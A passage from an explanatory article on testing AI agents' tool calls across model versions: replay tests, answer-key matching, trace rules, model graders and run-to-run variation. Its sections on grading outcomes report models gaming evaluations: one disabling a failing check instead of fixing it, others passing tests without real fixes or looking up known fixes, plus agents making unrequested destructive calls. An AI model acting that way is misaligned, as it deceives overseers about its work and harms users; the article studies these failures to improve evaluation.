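Chawla and Koul also made 192 small, deliberate changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would detect. Cut-point tests caught 51, and full replay caught none. Of the 141 changes that neither method caught, 110 made no difference to the decision on the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the checks ignore. None of these 141 let the original mistake happen again.

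Chawla and Koul ran the full replay 20 times without any divergence. Scripted stand-ins replaced the models in all six cases, so the repetitions only show that the replay software works and don't test whether a real model would behave consistently. The cases are also short, with three steps each and no loops or retries, and the researchers wrote the failures, fixes and checks together. They present the results as a validation of the mechanism and make no claim about how many faults it would find elsewhere.

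### Calls that nobody recorded

Chronicle's tests keep the model's decision and change the tool. To compare model versions, a tester would instead run the new model live and supply the recorded tool results. This works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If the new model lists the day's events before booking Dave's meeting, and the old model never did, there is no recorded list to return.

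Chronicle stops with an error if the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than before. But it retrieves results by the tool's name and the call's position, so from Chawla and Koul's description, a new model that looked up Sarah instead of Dave would apparently receive Dave's details. The call-count check also misses changes in the order of calls if each tool's count stays the same. The recorder in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) is stricter and ends the replay with an error at any divergence.

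Stopping avoids false results but loses the rest of the run. *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data from real services, tries to continue the run. It first looks for an exact match among its stored calls. If there is none, it gives the most similar stored calls to a model. If the new call means the same thing as a stored one, such as when a search term is plural instead of singular, the model returns the stored result unchanged. If a detail differs, such as the file format, the model writes a new result based on the stored ones. If the meaning differs, it returns an error. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs.

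*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning for groups, also has a model write the missing results, using the eight most similar stored calls as examples. It keeps these results separate from the real ones and logs every call that had no stored result, so that researchers can make those calls to the real service later.

Using recorded tool results biases version comparisons toward the old model. The recordings come from the old model's runs, so its calls will usually have stored results, while the new model's calls will more often return errors or made-up results. The new model could score worse just because it works differently. A tester can check for this by counting unrecorded calls separately for each version. If the new model has many more, the fair solution is to record those calls too and run both versions again. The first unrecorded call is also worth reading because it shows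 where the new model did something the old one hadn't.

### Running the tests automatically

Once the tests exist, a change to the agent can trigger them. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google argue in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers rely too heavily on benchmarks that score whole tasks, because when the score moves by a few points, developers can't tell why. They recommend adding behavioral tests, each of which checks one observable action. In their example, the test asks the agent for the weather in Mountain View, California, collects the names of the tools it called, and fails if web search is not among them, regardless of how the answer is worded.

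The team reruns the suite after a change to the prompt, a tool description or the model. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change over a single failed run, because the same model can pass one time and fail the next. They prefer to run tests in batches and track the pass rate over time. They also advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools for complex tasks with several good solutions.

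In Google's guide for Gemini CLI, for example, each test has a label stating whether the agent always passes it, usually passes it or usually fails it. New tests should start as "usually passes" and move up only after nightly runs have shown that they are stable. Whoever writes a test runs it at least three times before submitting it. A reporting script lists pass rates by model. One slightly odd rule is that every test must check for at least one tool call, which, read literally, rules out tests where the agent should call nothing.

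Anthropic's course describes a hypothetical failure at an insurance company. The tests run every night at 2 a.m. and whenever someone proposes a change to the agent's configuration. One test has Claude add debug logging to the claim status page. An employee shortens the agent's instruction file and removes a line that forbids logging whole responses, thinking that another safeguard covers it. Claude then logs everything, including a free-text note with a customer's phone number. Four of the test's five checks still pass, but the fifth fails and blocks the change.

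The sample script would be less suitable for comparing models because it installs whichever version of Claude Code is current and doesn't name a model. If a test passes one night and fails the next, the cause could be a new harness, a new model or chance. That may be good enough for a team watching for problems, but to compare two models, the tester has to pin the harness version and name both models.

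### Letting a model write the tests

Writing good test prompts takes time, so *MCPEval*, from Salesforce, uses models to write them. It gets tool descriptions from a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. One model writes tasks based on the descriptions, and a stronger model then tries each task with the real tools. If the stronger model succeeds, its tool calls become the reference answer; otherwise, the system rewrites the task and the model tries again. Liu and colleagues used this method to test ten models, all since superseded, on 676 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and sports.

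The reference answers came from GPT-4.1, so a high score for tool calls means that a model calls tools much as GPT-4.1 does. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest for matching arguments and for the order of calls. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.59 for choosing the same tools, against 0.79 for GPT-4o. But when another model judged how complete the results were, o3 scored 0.96 and GPT-4o 0.77. Liu and colleagues conclude that o3 may have approached the tasks differently. In a comparison of versions, the same effect could make an improvement look like a regression.

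The checking stage also tends to remove the hardest tasks, because the system rewrites tasks until the stronger model can do them. Those are the tasks where a newer model would have the most room to improve. The rewriting also adds any missing information that the tools need, so it removes requests like the one for the weather with no place given. Such requests show whether a model asks or guesses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic check can approve wrong reference answers, especially for ambiguous tasks, and that invented tasks may not resemble real use.

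A human reviewer can remove generated tasks that have wrong answers or reveal the tool's name, and can add tasks drawn from real failures. The set must then stay fixed, like any other, because generating a new one for each release would change the prompts at the same time as the model.

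## How does a program judge whether a tool was used correctly?

A trace records the calls a model made, and a grader judges whether they were correct. The grader can compare each call with an answer key, compare the final state of the environment with a target, apply rules to the trace, or have another model judge the trace. The same run may pass under one method and fail under another, so whether a new version looks better or worse than the old one can depend on the grader.

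### Matching a call to an answer key

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of whether models write tool calls correctly. Its main method is abstract syntax tree (AST) matching, in which a program parses the model's call into its parts and compares each part with a reference call. The functions don't have to run, so the method scales to thousands of them, including private ones that the tester couldn't run.

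One of the leaderboard's questions, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, is about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, with three required arguments: the number of trials and the number of successes, both integers, and the probability of success, a decimal. Structural matching would grade some possible calls like this:

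```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)         pass
calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)         pass (order is irrelevant)
binomial(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)                          fail: wrong function name
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)                fail: p is missing
calc_binomial_probability(n="twenty", k=5, p=0.6)   fail: wrong type
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.06)        fail: wrong value
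```

Some arguments have several acceptable values, such as "Illinois" and "IL", so BFCL's key lists the allowed values for each one. A correct value missing from the list still fails. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) found many such cases in the output of GPT-5.3-chat. In one, the model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the checker rejected the call because the key had them in the opposite order. In another, the model left out `page=0`, and the checker counted the argument as missing even though the tool's description gave 0 as the default.

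Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more lenient checker that ignores the order of simple lists, accepts omitted defaults and treats very similar phrases as equal. On BFCL's own single-turn questions, this raised GPT-5.3-chat's score only from 84.1% to 86.7%. But when they added four other collections of tool-calling questions, for 155,611 questions in all, BFCL's checker accepted 35.1% of the answers and theirs accepted 85.8%. BFCL's checker was never meant for the added collections, and it crashes on some of their argument types. A tester who reuses a checker for new tools should read a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score. The lenient checker may instead accept incorrect calls, since similar phrases can mean different things.

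Strict matching can also create false regressions. If a new model version starts leaving out default values, its score falls even though the tools do what they did before.

### Several turns, and turns without a call

The leaderboard now tests more than single calls. According to Berkeley's page for the software, version 2 added functions and prompts from companies and open-source contributors, and version 3 added conversations with several turns. The current version, V4, adds web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to format. The latest package release listed on that page is 2026.3.23.

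Some of the questions test whether a model can recognize when not to call a tool. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), which reuses the leaderboard's categories, describes one called irrelevance detection, in which none of the available tools fits the request and the model must not call any. In two of the multi-turn categories, a necessary tool or piece of information is missing at some point in the conversation, and the model should then explain the problem or ask a question.

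*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) starts from the code that grades the multi-turn conversations. The model works with simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. After each user turn, the checker runs the reference calls on a second copy of the services. The turn passes if both copies have the same visible state and every result from the reference calls also appears among the model's results.

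Extra calls are not penalized as long as the final state is right. If the user asks the model to delete a file, a model that deletes it, creates it again and deletes it a second time still passes. A model that asks "Are you sure?" fails, because the user's lines are scripted in advance, so no answer comes and the file is still there when the turn ends. In the basic set of 200 conversations, 322 of the 734 turns require at least one destructive action, such as deleting a file, sending a message or placing an order. The reference solutions never ask for confirmation first.

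### Comparing the final state with a target

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline, and another model plays the customer. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database and must follow a written policy. *τ-bench* grades the database at the end of the conversation, so the agent and the customer can word things however they like.

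One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows a single return or exchange per order. The answer key therefore contains one change to the database and two numbers:

```
call:       return_delivered_order_items
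order:      #W2890441
item:       2366567022 (the water bottle)
refund to:  credit_card_1061405
the agent's messages must include: "54.04", "41.64"
```

The score for the task is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain both numbers. The agent can look up the order as often as it likes, because reading doesn't change the database. If it returns the bottle but refunds the wrong card, r_action is 0 and so is the score. An agent that tells Mei she'll save "about $54" also fails, since the program looks for the exact text.

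This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and correct runs would end in different states. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with zero or low success rates.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. Those scores are out of date, but the weakness that Yao and colleagues pointed out in their own method still applies. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return. An agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks, so τ-bench's database check gives both the same score. BFCL's multi-turn test, by contrast, fails a model for asking permission.

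### Rules over the trace

A rule over the trace can check for a confirmation directly, or for anything else in the record. For the meeting with Dave, a tester might write these:

```
require  get_contact(name="Dave") before create_calendar_event
require  Dave's correct address among the attendees
forbid   send_email
limit    one successful create_calendar_event
```

The run recorded in the previous section passes all four rules. The model first sent the time in the wrong format, but only its second attempt created an event. A run that also sent Dave three emails would fail the third rule.

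Kovalenko and Redchych added rules of this kind to BFCL. Their program replays a recorded conversation call by call and counts failed calls, repeated reads, repeated changes, and destructive calls that are absent from the reference. A conversation passes their stricter test only if it passes BFCL's check and contains neither repeated changes nor these destructive calls.

On the basic conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model trained for tool calling, beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 77.0% to 71.5% on the official score, but Claude led by 69.0% to 62.5% on the stricter score. The Llama model had made 48 destructive calls that nobody requested, and Claude had made 17. The stricter score hardly changed the ranking among the 11 open models.

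To apply such rules, the program has to know what each tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in the simulators, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 change it. A program could not decide which of those changes were destructive, so two people and two models each labelled the functions. They disagreed on questions such as whether overwriting a file counts as deleting its contents. Kovalenko and Redchych cautiously classed a function as destructive if any of the four did, for a total of 24. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls under one annotator's labels and 201 under the final labels. The choice of labels barely changed the ranking of the models, but a tester who changed the labels between tests of two model versions could easily produce a false regression.

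Adding a scripted user who answers the model's questions raised Haiku's average score by 4.4 points, mostly because Haiku got the clarifications it asked for. Models rarely asked for permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed.

### A model as grader

Some judgments are hard to write as rules. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Paris without giving a date. One model replies, "What day would you like to travel?" and another replies, "All done!" Neither has made a call, so a program that checks only whether a call was made would pass both. *RealControlBench* (2026) keeps BFCL's checks and adds a grading model, Qwen3-8B, at the turn where the information or tool is missing. The grader receives the conversation, the tool descriptions and the tool results, but not the reference answer, and judges whether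 the reply asks for the right thing or explains the limitation.

Models are less dependable for checking exact values. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the user wants to buy 150 shares at the current price:

```
get_stock_info(symbol="OMEG")
   -> current price: 457.23
place_order(symbol="OMEG", amount=150, order_type="Buy", price=557.23)
```

If an order looks reasonable but one digit of the price is wrong, a program that compares the price with the expected one will always catch the error. When Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong model to grade calls, it often passed ones with subtly wrong values. They rejected the method as expensive, inconsistent and unreliable for structured output, though they still used a model as one of several checks on their own checker.

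*CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool calls in conversation, uses a program to check that function names, numbers and other non-text values match the key exactly, and a trained scoring model to judge how well text arguments agree with the key. This makes sense for a calendar booking, where "Meeting with Dave" and "Meeting: Dave" are equally good titles, but 4pm is wrong if the user asked for 3pm.

Model graders do better with more information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses models to search its test records for cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, these models became more reliable when given each task's intended solution, and did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models, and people check the flagged cases.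 It starts with models that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but would never see the cases the models missed.

### Separating kinds of failure

ToolFailBench, the 2026 test by Soni in which a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, sorts failures into types. Suppose the tool gives a share price of $212 and the model is likely to remember $187. With these invented values, the labels work like this:

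```
calls the tool, answers $212                        correct
no call, answers $187                               Tool-Skip
calls the tool, answers $187                        Result-Ignore
calls the tool, answers $212 with an invented date  Output-Fabrication
```

Another 250 tasks come with the same tools but don't need them, such as questions the model can answer from general knowledge. Calling a tool on one of these tasks counts as Unnecessary-Tool-Use, and a wrong answer without a tool call has its own label.

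A rule-based program and two grading models each label every trace, and the majority label is used. The program looks for an executed call, then checks whether the answer includes the returned value and whether it adds any details that the tool didn't supply. The grading models are included to accept correct paraphrases that the program would reject.

Soni reports results for 19 models, including the six below. "Clean use" means that the model called the tool and used its result. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last is a percentage of the tasks that don't.

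| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

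Grok-4.3 scored highest, but its lead over the runner-up, another Grok model at 84.1%, was small enough to be due to chance. The failure types are more informative than the ranking. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same share of clean use, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored the tool's result eight times as often, while Qwen3.6-27B skipped the tool more often. If these were two versions of one product, the pass rate would barely change even though the developer had a new problem to fix.

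The two Llama models called tools almost regardless of the question. Llama-3.1-70B correctly handled only 9% of the tasks that needed no tool, compared with 98% for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B. Newer releases have replaced many of the 19 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Each task is also a single question, so the results don't cover failures that build up over a long series of calls.

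The choice of grader affected the scores too. Average clean use was 71.1% when the program graded alone and 75.0% by majority vote. One grading model was about six points stricter than the other, both for models from its own family and for the rest. A tester who graded the old version with one and the new version with the other would see a change of about six points caused by the switch in graders.

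Letting the graders vote on everything is questionable. The trace shows whether a call took place, yet the three raters agreed on the Tool-Skip label only 89% of the time. It would be safer to have the program check the facts in the trace and use the models only to judge whether the answer used the result.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also traces failures to their source, with separate scores for choosing the tool, filling in its arguments and handling what it returns. The study tested seven models and deliberately disturbed each stage. Disturbing the tool's output harmed performance the most, which is another reason to grade more than the call itself.

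### Grading the outcome or the path

Testers disagree about whether to grade the agent's result or the steps it took to get there. The argument against grading the steps is that most tasks have more than one good solution. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The model has to make three calls, and since none depends on another, all six possible orders are correct, but a rule that requires one particular order would fail the other five.

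Even a rule that seems obviously right can fail a good run. In the task with Dave, the model first has to find an email from Acme Corp. If that email contains Dave's address, the model can book the meeting without looking him up, but the rule requiring `get_contact` will fail it. Kovalenko and Redchych considered requiring a model to read data before changing it, but dropped the rule because BFCL's own reference solutions break it. They kept only rules that every reference solution passes. BFCL's developers seem to have had similar doubts, since their code includes a disabled check on the order of calls.

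Grading the outcome also gives models credit for recovering from mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues let eight models keep working through each BFCL turn, between 12% and 45% of each model's successful turns included at least one failed call. Depending on the product, a developer may want this persistence or find the failed calls unwelcome.

A program that grades only the outcome can pass an agent that reached the right result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. CAISI describes two forms of this in its 2025 review of old test records. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer, for example in a published solution online, instead of working it out. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. One model, asked to fix a fault that made a check in the code fail, disabled the check instead.

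Successful cases were fairly rare in CAISI's records. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real past bugs in public software. On this benchmark, the 2025 model o3 passed two of 498 tasks by reading a later version of the code, and o4-mini, also from 2025, passed five by writing changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't properly fix the bug. CAISI also found that some of its own instructions had been unclear, and that on one security test it hadn't told the models not to look up solutions.

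The problem was much larger in a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor used a model to review 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro, another test built from past bugs. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project's history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

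If Opus 4.8 had been unable to fix any of the bugs it looked up solutions for, its score would have dropped to about 32%. So unless the auditing model flagged far too many runs, Opus could usually fix the bug itself but looked up the answer anyway. The outcome check had hidden this tendency more than a lack of ability. Some of the actual drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

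On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at their highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment. In the restricted environment, the lead shrank to 6.0 points because Opus 4.8's score fell while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore depended on access to the history and the internet. Cursor has a commercial reason to prefer its own private benchmark, but it published an even larger drop for its own model, which makes the finding more credible.

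Whether finding a published solution counts as misuse depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants its bugs fixed may be glad that the agent found one, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. Someone measuring whether a model can diagnose a bug has to block access to the answer or read the trace. CAISI recommends telling the agent the rules in the prompt and enforcing them by discarding runs that break them or having a grading model fail those runs automatically.

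When comparing tool use across versions, it makes sense to grade success by the outcome and to write path rules only for actions that would be wrong on any path, such as using a forbidden tool or paying twice. The pipeline can still count everything else, including searches and repeated reads, without treating a change in those counts as a failure. A jump in web searches would then be a reason to read the traces, even if the pass rate had risen.

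### When the answer key is wrong

All of these methods except open-ended grading by a model require someone to write down the right answer, and published tests contain many mistakes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a site that tracks agent reliability, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The problems include incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks.

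Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so tasks with known problems account for nearly half of the total score. The two highest accuracy scores on Princeton's page for the full set are 58.8% and 58.4%, which differ by much less than one task is worth. The problems remained even though Yao and colleagues had repeatedly revised the instructions after watching a model attempt them.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems in the 506 entries they took from *CONFETTI*. They had GPT-5 compare each answer with its conversation and flag likely errors, and a person then accepted, rejected or edited each proposed correction. They changed 71 answers, or 14%. They also clarified the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because of a missing date. In one entry, a user asked to fly on "the 25th of December", and the answer key had December 25, 2023. A model that assumed a different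 year, or sensibly asked which one, would have failed.

A faulty key can make the comparison unfair even if both versions are graded against it, since the old model may happen to make the same mistake as the key. When a call doesn't match the key, the call may be wrong, the key may be wrong, both may be wrong, or both may be right. To clean up training data, *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has a model choose among these four possibilities and automatically replaces any key the model judges to be wrong with the tested model's call. In a comparison of versions, this could bias the key toward whichever model was tested first, so a person should approve each change.

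## How much does the same model vary between identical runs?

A tester who gives one model the request about Dave ten times, with the same tools and a freshly restored calendar, will often get several different traces. The model may search the mailbox for "Acme Corp" in one run and "Acme" in the next, or look Dave up in only some runs. Anyone comparing versions needs to know how large this variation is, because a difference between the old and new models means little if two batches of runs by the old model differ just as much.

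### Why identical prompts give different traces

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random using these probabilities. The temperature setting changes the probabilities. At 1, the software uses them as they are, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. If a model gives `get_contact` a 90% chance of being its next call and `create_calendar_event` 10%, about one run in ten will skip the lookup at temperature 1, and none should at temperature 0.

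Runs can differ even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

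Rounding causes this variation. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, a computer can evaluate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. A different chip or software version can also change the arithmetic.

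When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of the fix. People who run their own open-weight models can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service can't control the batches and often can't set the temperature either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can't set the temperature on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

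Small early differences between runs can grow when the model is part of an agent, because the result of each call affects the next one. For example, if one run searches for "Acme Corp" and finds an email with Dave's address, but another searches for "Acme" and misses that email, only the second run needs another tool call to look up the address.

### Measuring the difference between two traces

Yagubyan's 2026 study, the source of the Dave task, measured this variation. Its 19 tasks cover finding information, scheduling, calculation, jobs that combine several tools, and deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The simulated tools always return the same result for the same input, so they add no variation. The six models attempted every task ten times at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers, producing 1,140 traces.

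Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two traces and ignores the arguments. It uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of names into the other:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer list)

Argument consistency compares the first call in one trace with the first call in the other, then the second with the second, and so on. Each argument name and its value count as one pair:

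overlap at one step = pairs in both calls ÷ distinct pairs in either call

The score is the average overlap across the steps that both traces reach. Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, and Yagubyan averages each measure over all of them. Here are two invented runs of the Dave task:

```
Run A
1. search_emails(query="Acme Corp")
2. get_contact(name="Dave")
3. create_calendar_event(title="Meeting with Dave", date="2026-03-04",
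   time="15:00", duration=60, attendees=["dave@acme.example"])

Run B
1. search_emails(query="Acme")
2. get_contact(name="Dave")
3. create_calendar_event(title="Meeting: Dave", date="2026-03-04",
   time="15:00", duration=60, attendees=["dave@acme.example"])

Tool sequence similarity:  1 - 0/3 = 1.00

Argument overlap, step 1:  0/2 = 0.00
                  step 2:  1/1 = 1.00
                  step 3:  4/6 = 0.67
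Argument consistency:      (0.00 + 1.00 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.56
```

Both runs book the same meeting, but argument consistency is only 0.56. If Run B had listed the day's events instead of looking Dave up, one of the three tool names would differ and sequence similarity would be 0.67.

These measures don't distinguish serious differences from trivial ones. If Run B looked Dave up before searching the mailbox, the swap would be harmless, but undoing it would take two substitutions, so sequence similarity would fall to 0.33. If Run B skipped the lookup and invented Dave's address, undoing the change would take only one edit, and the score would be higher, at 0.67. A missing call also shifts all the later ones, so argument consistency would compare the booking in one run with the lookup in the other, and their arguments wouldn't overlap. Yagubyan acknowledges this flaw.

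### What Yagubyan found

Across identical runs, the models mostly called the same tools in the same order (average tool sequence similarity was 0.87) but filled in the arguments differently (average argument consistency was 0.69).

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
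| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The models' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so an automated test that compares them with a stored copy would fail on almost every run.

Vague requests produced more variation than clear ones. Argument consistency was 0.52 for the vague tasks and 0.72 for the rest, and sequence similarity was 0.79 and 0.89, respectively. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer requests improves consistency more than switching models does. That is reasonable for arguments, where the differences between models could be due to chance. It looks doubtful for tool sequences, because Llama scored at least 0.16 below every other model, while the vague tasks scored only 0.10 below the clear ones.

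When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore check only the first two calls of each run against a reference, but this would have missed the other 40%. The 60% figure is also weak evidence about a coding agent that makes a hundred calls, because even the hard tasks in this test took only three calls on average, which left few later steps where a first difference could appear.

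### Can a repeatable sequence stand in for a correct one?

Yagubyan proposes tool sequence similarity as a measure of reliability that needs no answer key. To test this, Yagubyan counted a run as correct if it called the required tools, supplied sensible values for the main arguments and answered the request. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. When a model's sequence similarity on a task was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when similarity was low. Argument consistency had no clear relation to correctness, which would be expected if most arguments differed only in the way "Acme" and "Acme Corp" do.

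The gap between 90.2% and 61.2% makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The correlation between sequence similarity and correctness was 0.32, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Computed on ranks instead of raw scores, the correlation was 0.42. It's unclear which groups the two percentages describe. Yagubyan writes that the split was at the median, but a chart caption gives almost the same figures for the top and bottom thirds, with 77% for the middle third, so the comparison may leave that third out.

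The scoring itself creates part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency. A run that leaves out a required tool is wrong by definition, and the omission also lowers sequence similarity if other runs include the tool. Difficult tasks may also make a model both less accurate and more variable, without one causing the other. The percentages describe sets of ten runs, so they don't show whether the run with the unusual sequence is the one that fails.

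The models are also old, and none are from 2026. Ten runs per task gave only moderately stable similarity scores. When Yagubyan split the runs in half, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66. Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs in future work.

More recent figures are strong evidence against using sequence similarity to compare models. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, score the order of an agent's actions with the same edit-distance formula. One of their tests is GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the most repeatable order of actions scored 0.79 for order but answered only 30.8% of questions correctly. The most accurate agent answered 79.2% correctly and scored 0.61 for order. Across all 15 agents on the page, the correlation between accuracy and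 sequence similarity is almost exactly zero.

Sequence similarity is still useful for flagging changes on a single task. If a model has always made the same three calls and a new version produces four different call sequences in ten runs, someone should read the traces. The score alone can't show which version is better, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### The chance of succeeding every time

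Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, grade each run against an answer key and measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. This differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass@k suits jobs such as writing code, where a developer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. pass^k is more relevant to a customer service agent, which has to get it right for each customer.

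If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The chance of at least one success in eight runs (pass@8) is nearly 100%, but the same model scores poorly on pass^8, which requires all eight runs to succeed.

To estimate pass^k from real data, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

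C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages the estimates over the tasks. For example, with ten runs, nine successes and k = 8, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20. Had all ten runs succeeded, it would be 1. The estimate for a single task is therefore very noisy, though it is right on average. It also needs at least k runs per task, so five runs can't give an estimate of pass^8.

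Calculating pass^k requires the pass rate on each task, not just the average. Take ten tasks with an average pass rate of 90%. If the model has a 90% chance of passing each task, pass^8 is 43%. If it always passes nine tasks and always fails the tenth, pass^8 is 90%. Raising the average to the eighth power gives the right answer only when all the tasks are equally hard; otherwise the result is too low.

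Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but passed the same task eight times in a row only about 25% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others. Some of its failures may also have come from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

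Two versions with the same pass rate can fail in different patterns, and only repeated runs of each task will show the difference. If a new version always fails the same task, the developer can reproduce the failure and keep the agent away from that kind of request until it is fixed. If failures are scattered across every task, the developer can't avoid them by limiting which tasks the agent handles.

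### Have newer models become more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, and ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They measured how much the order of actions, the mix of actions, the cost and the time varied from run to run.

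They also measured outcome consistency, which for each task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Because so few runs leave room for luck, a task with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, so testers should use the same number of runs for every version.

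The first draft's formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, uses the corrected formula. Scores from before the correction, including the 30% to 75% range in the researchers' blog post, aren't comparable with current ones.

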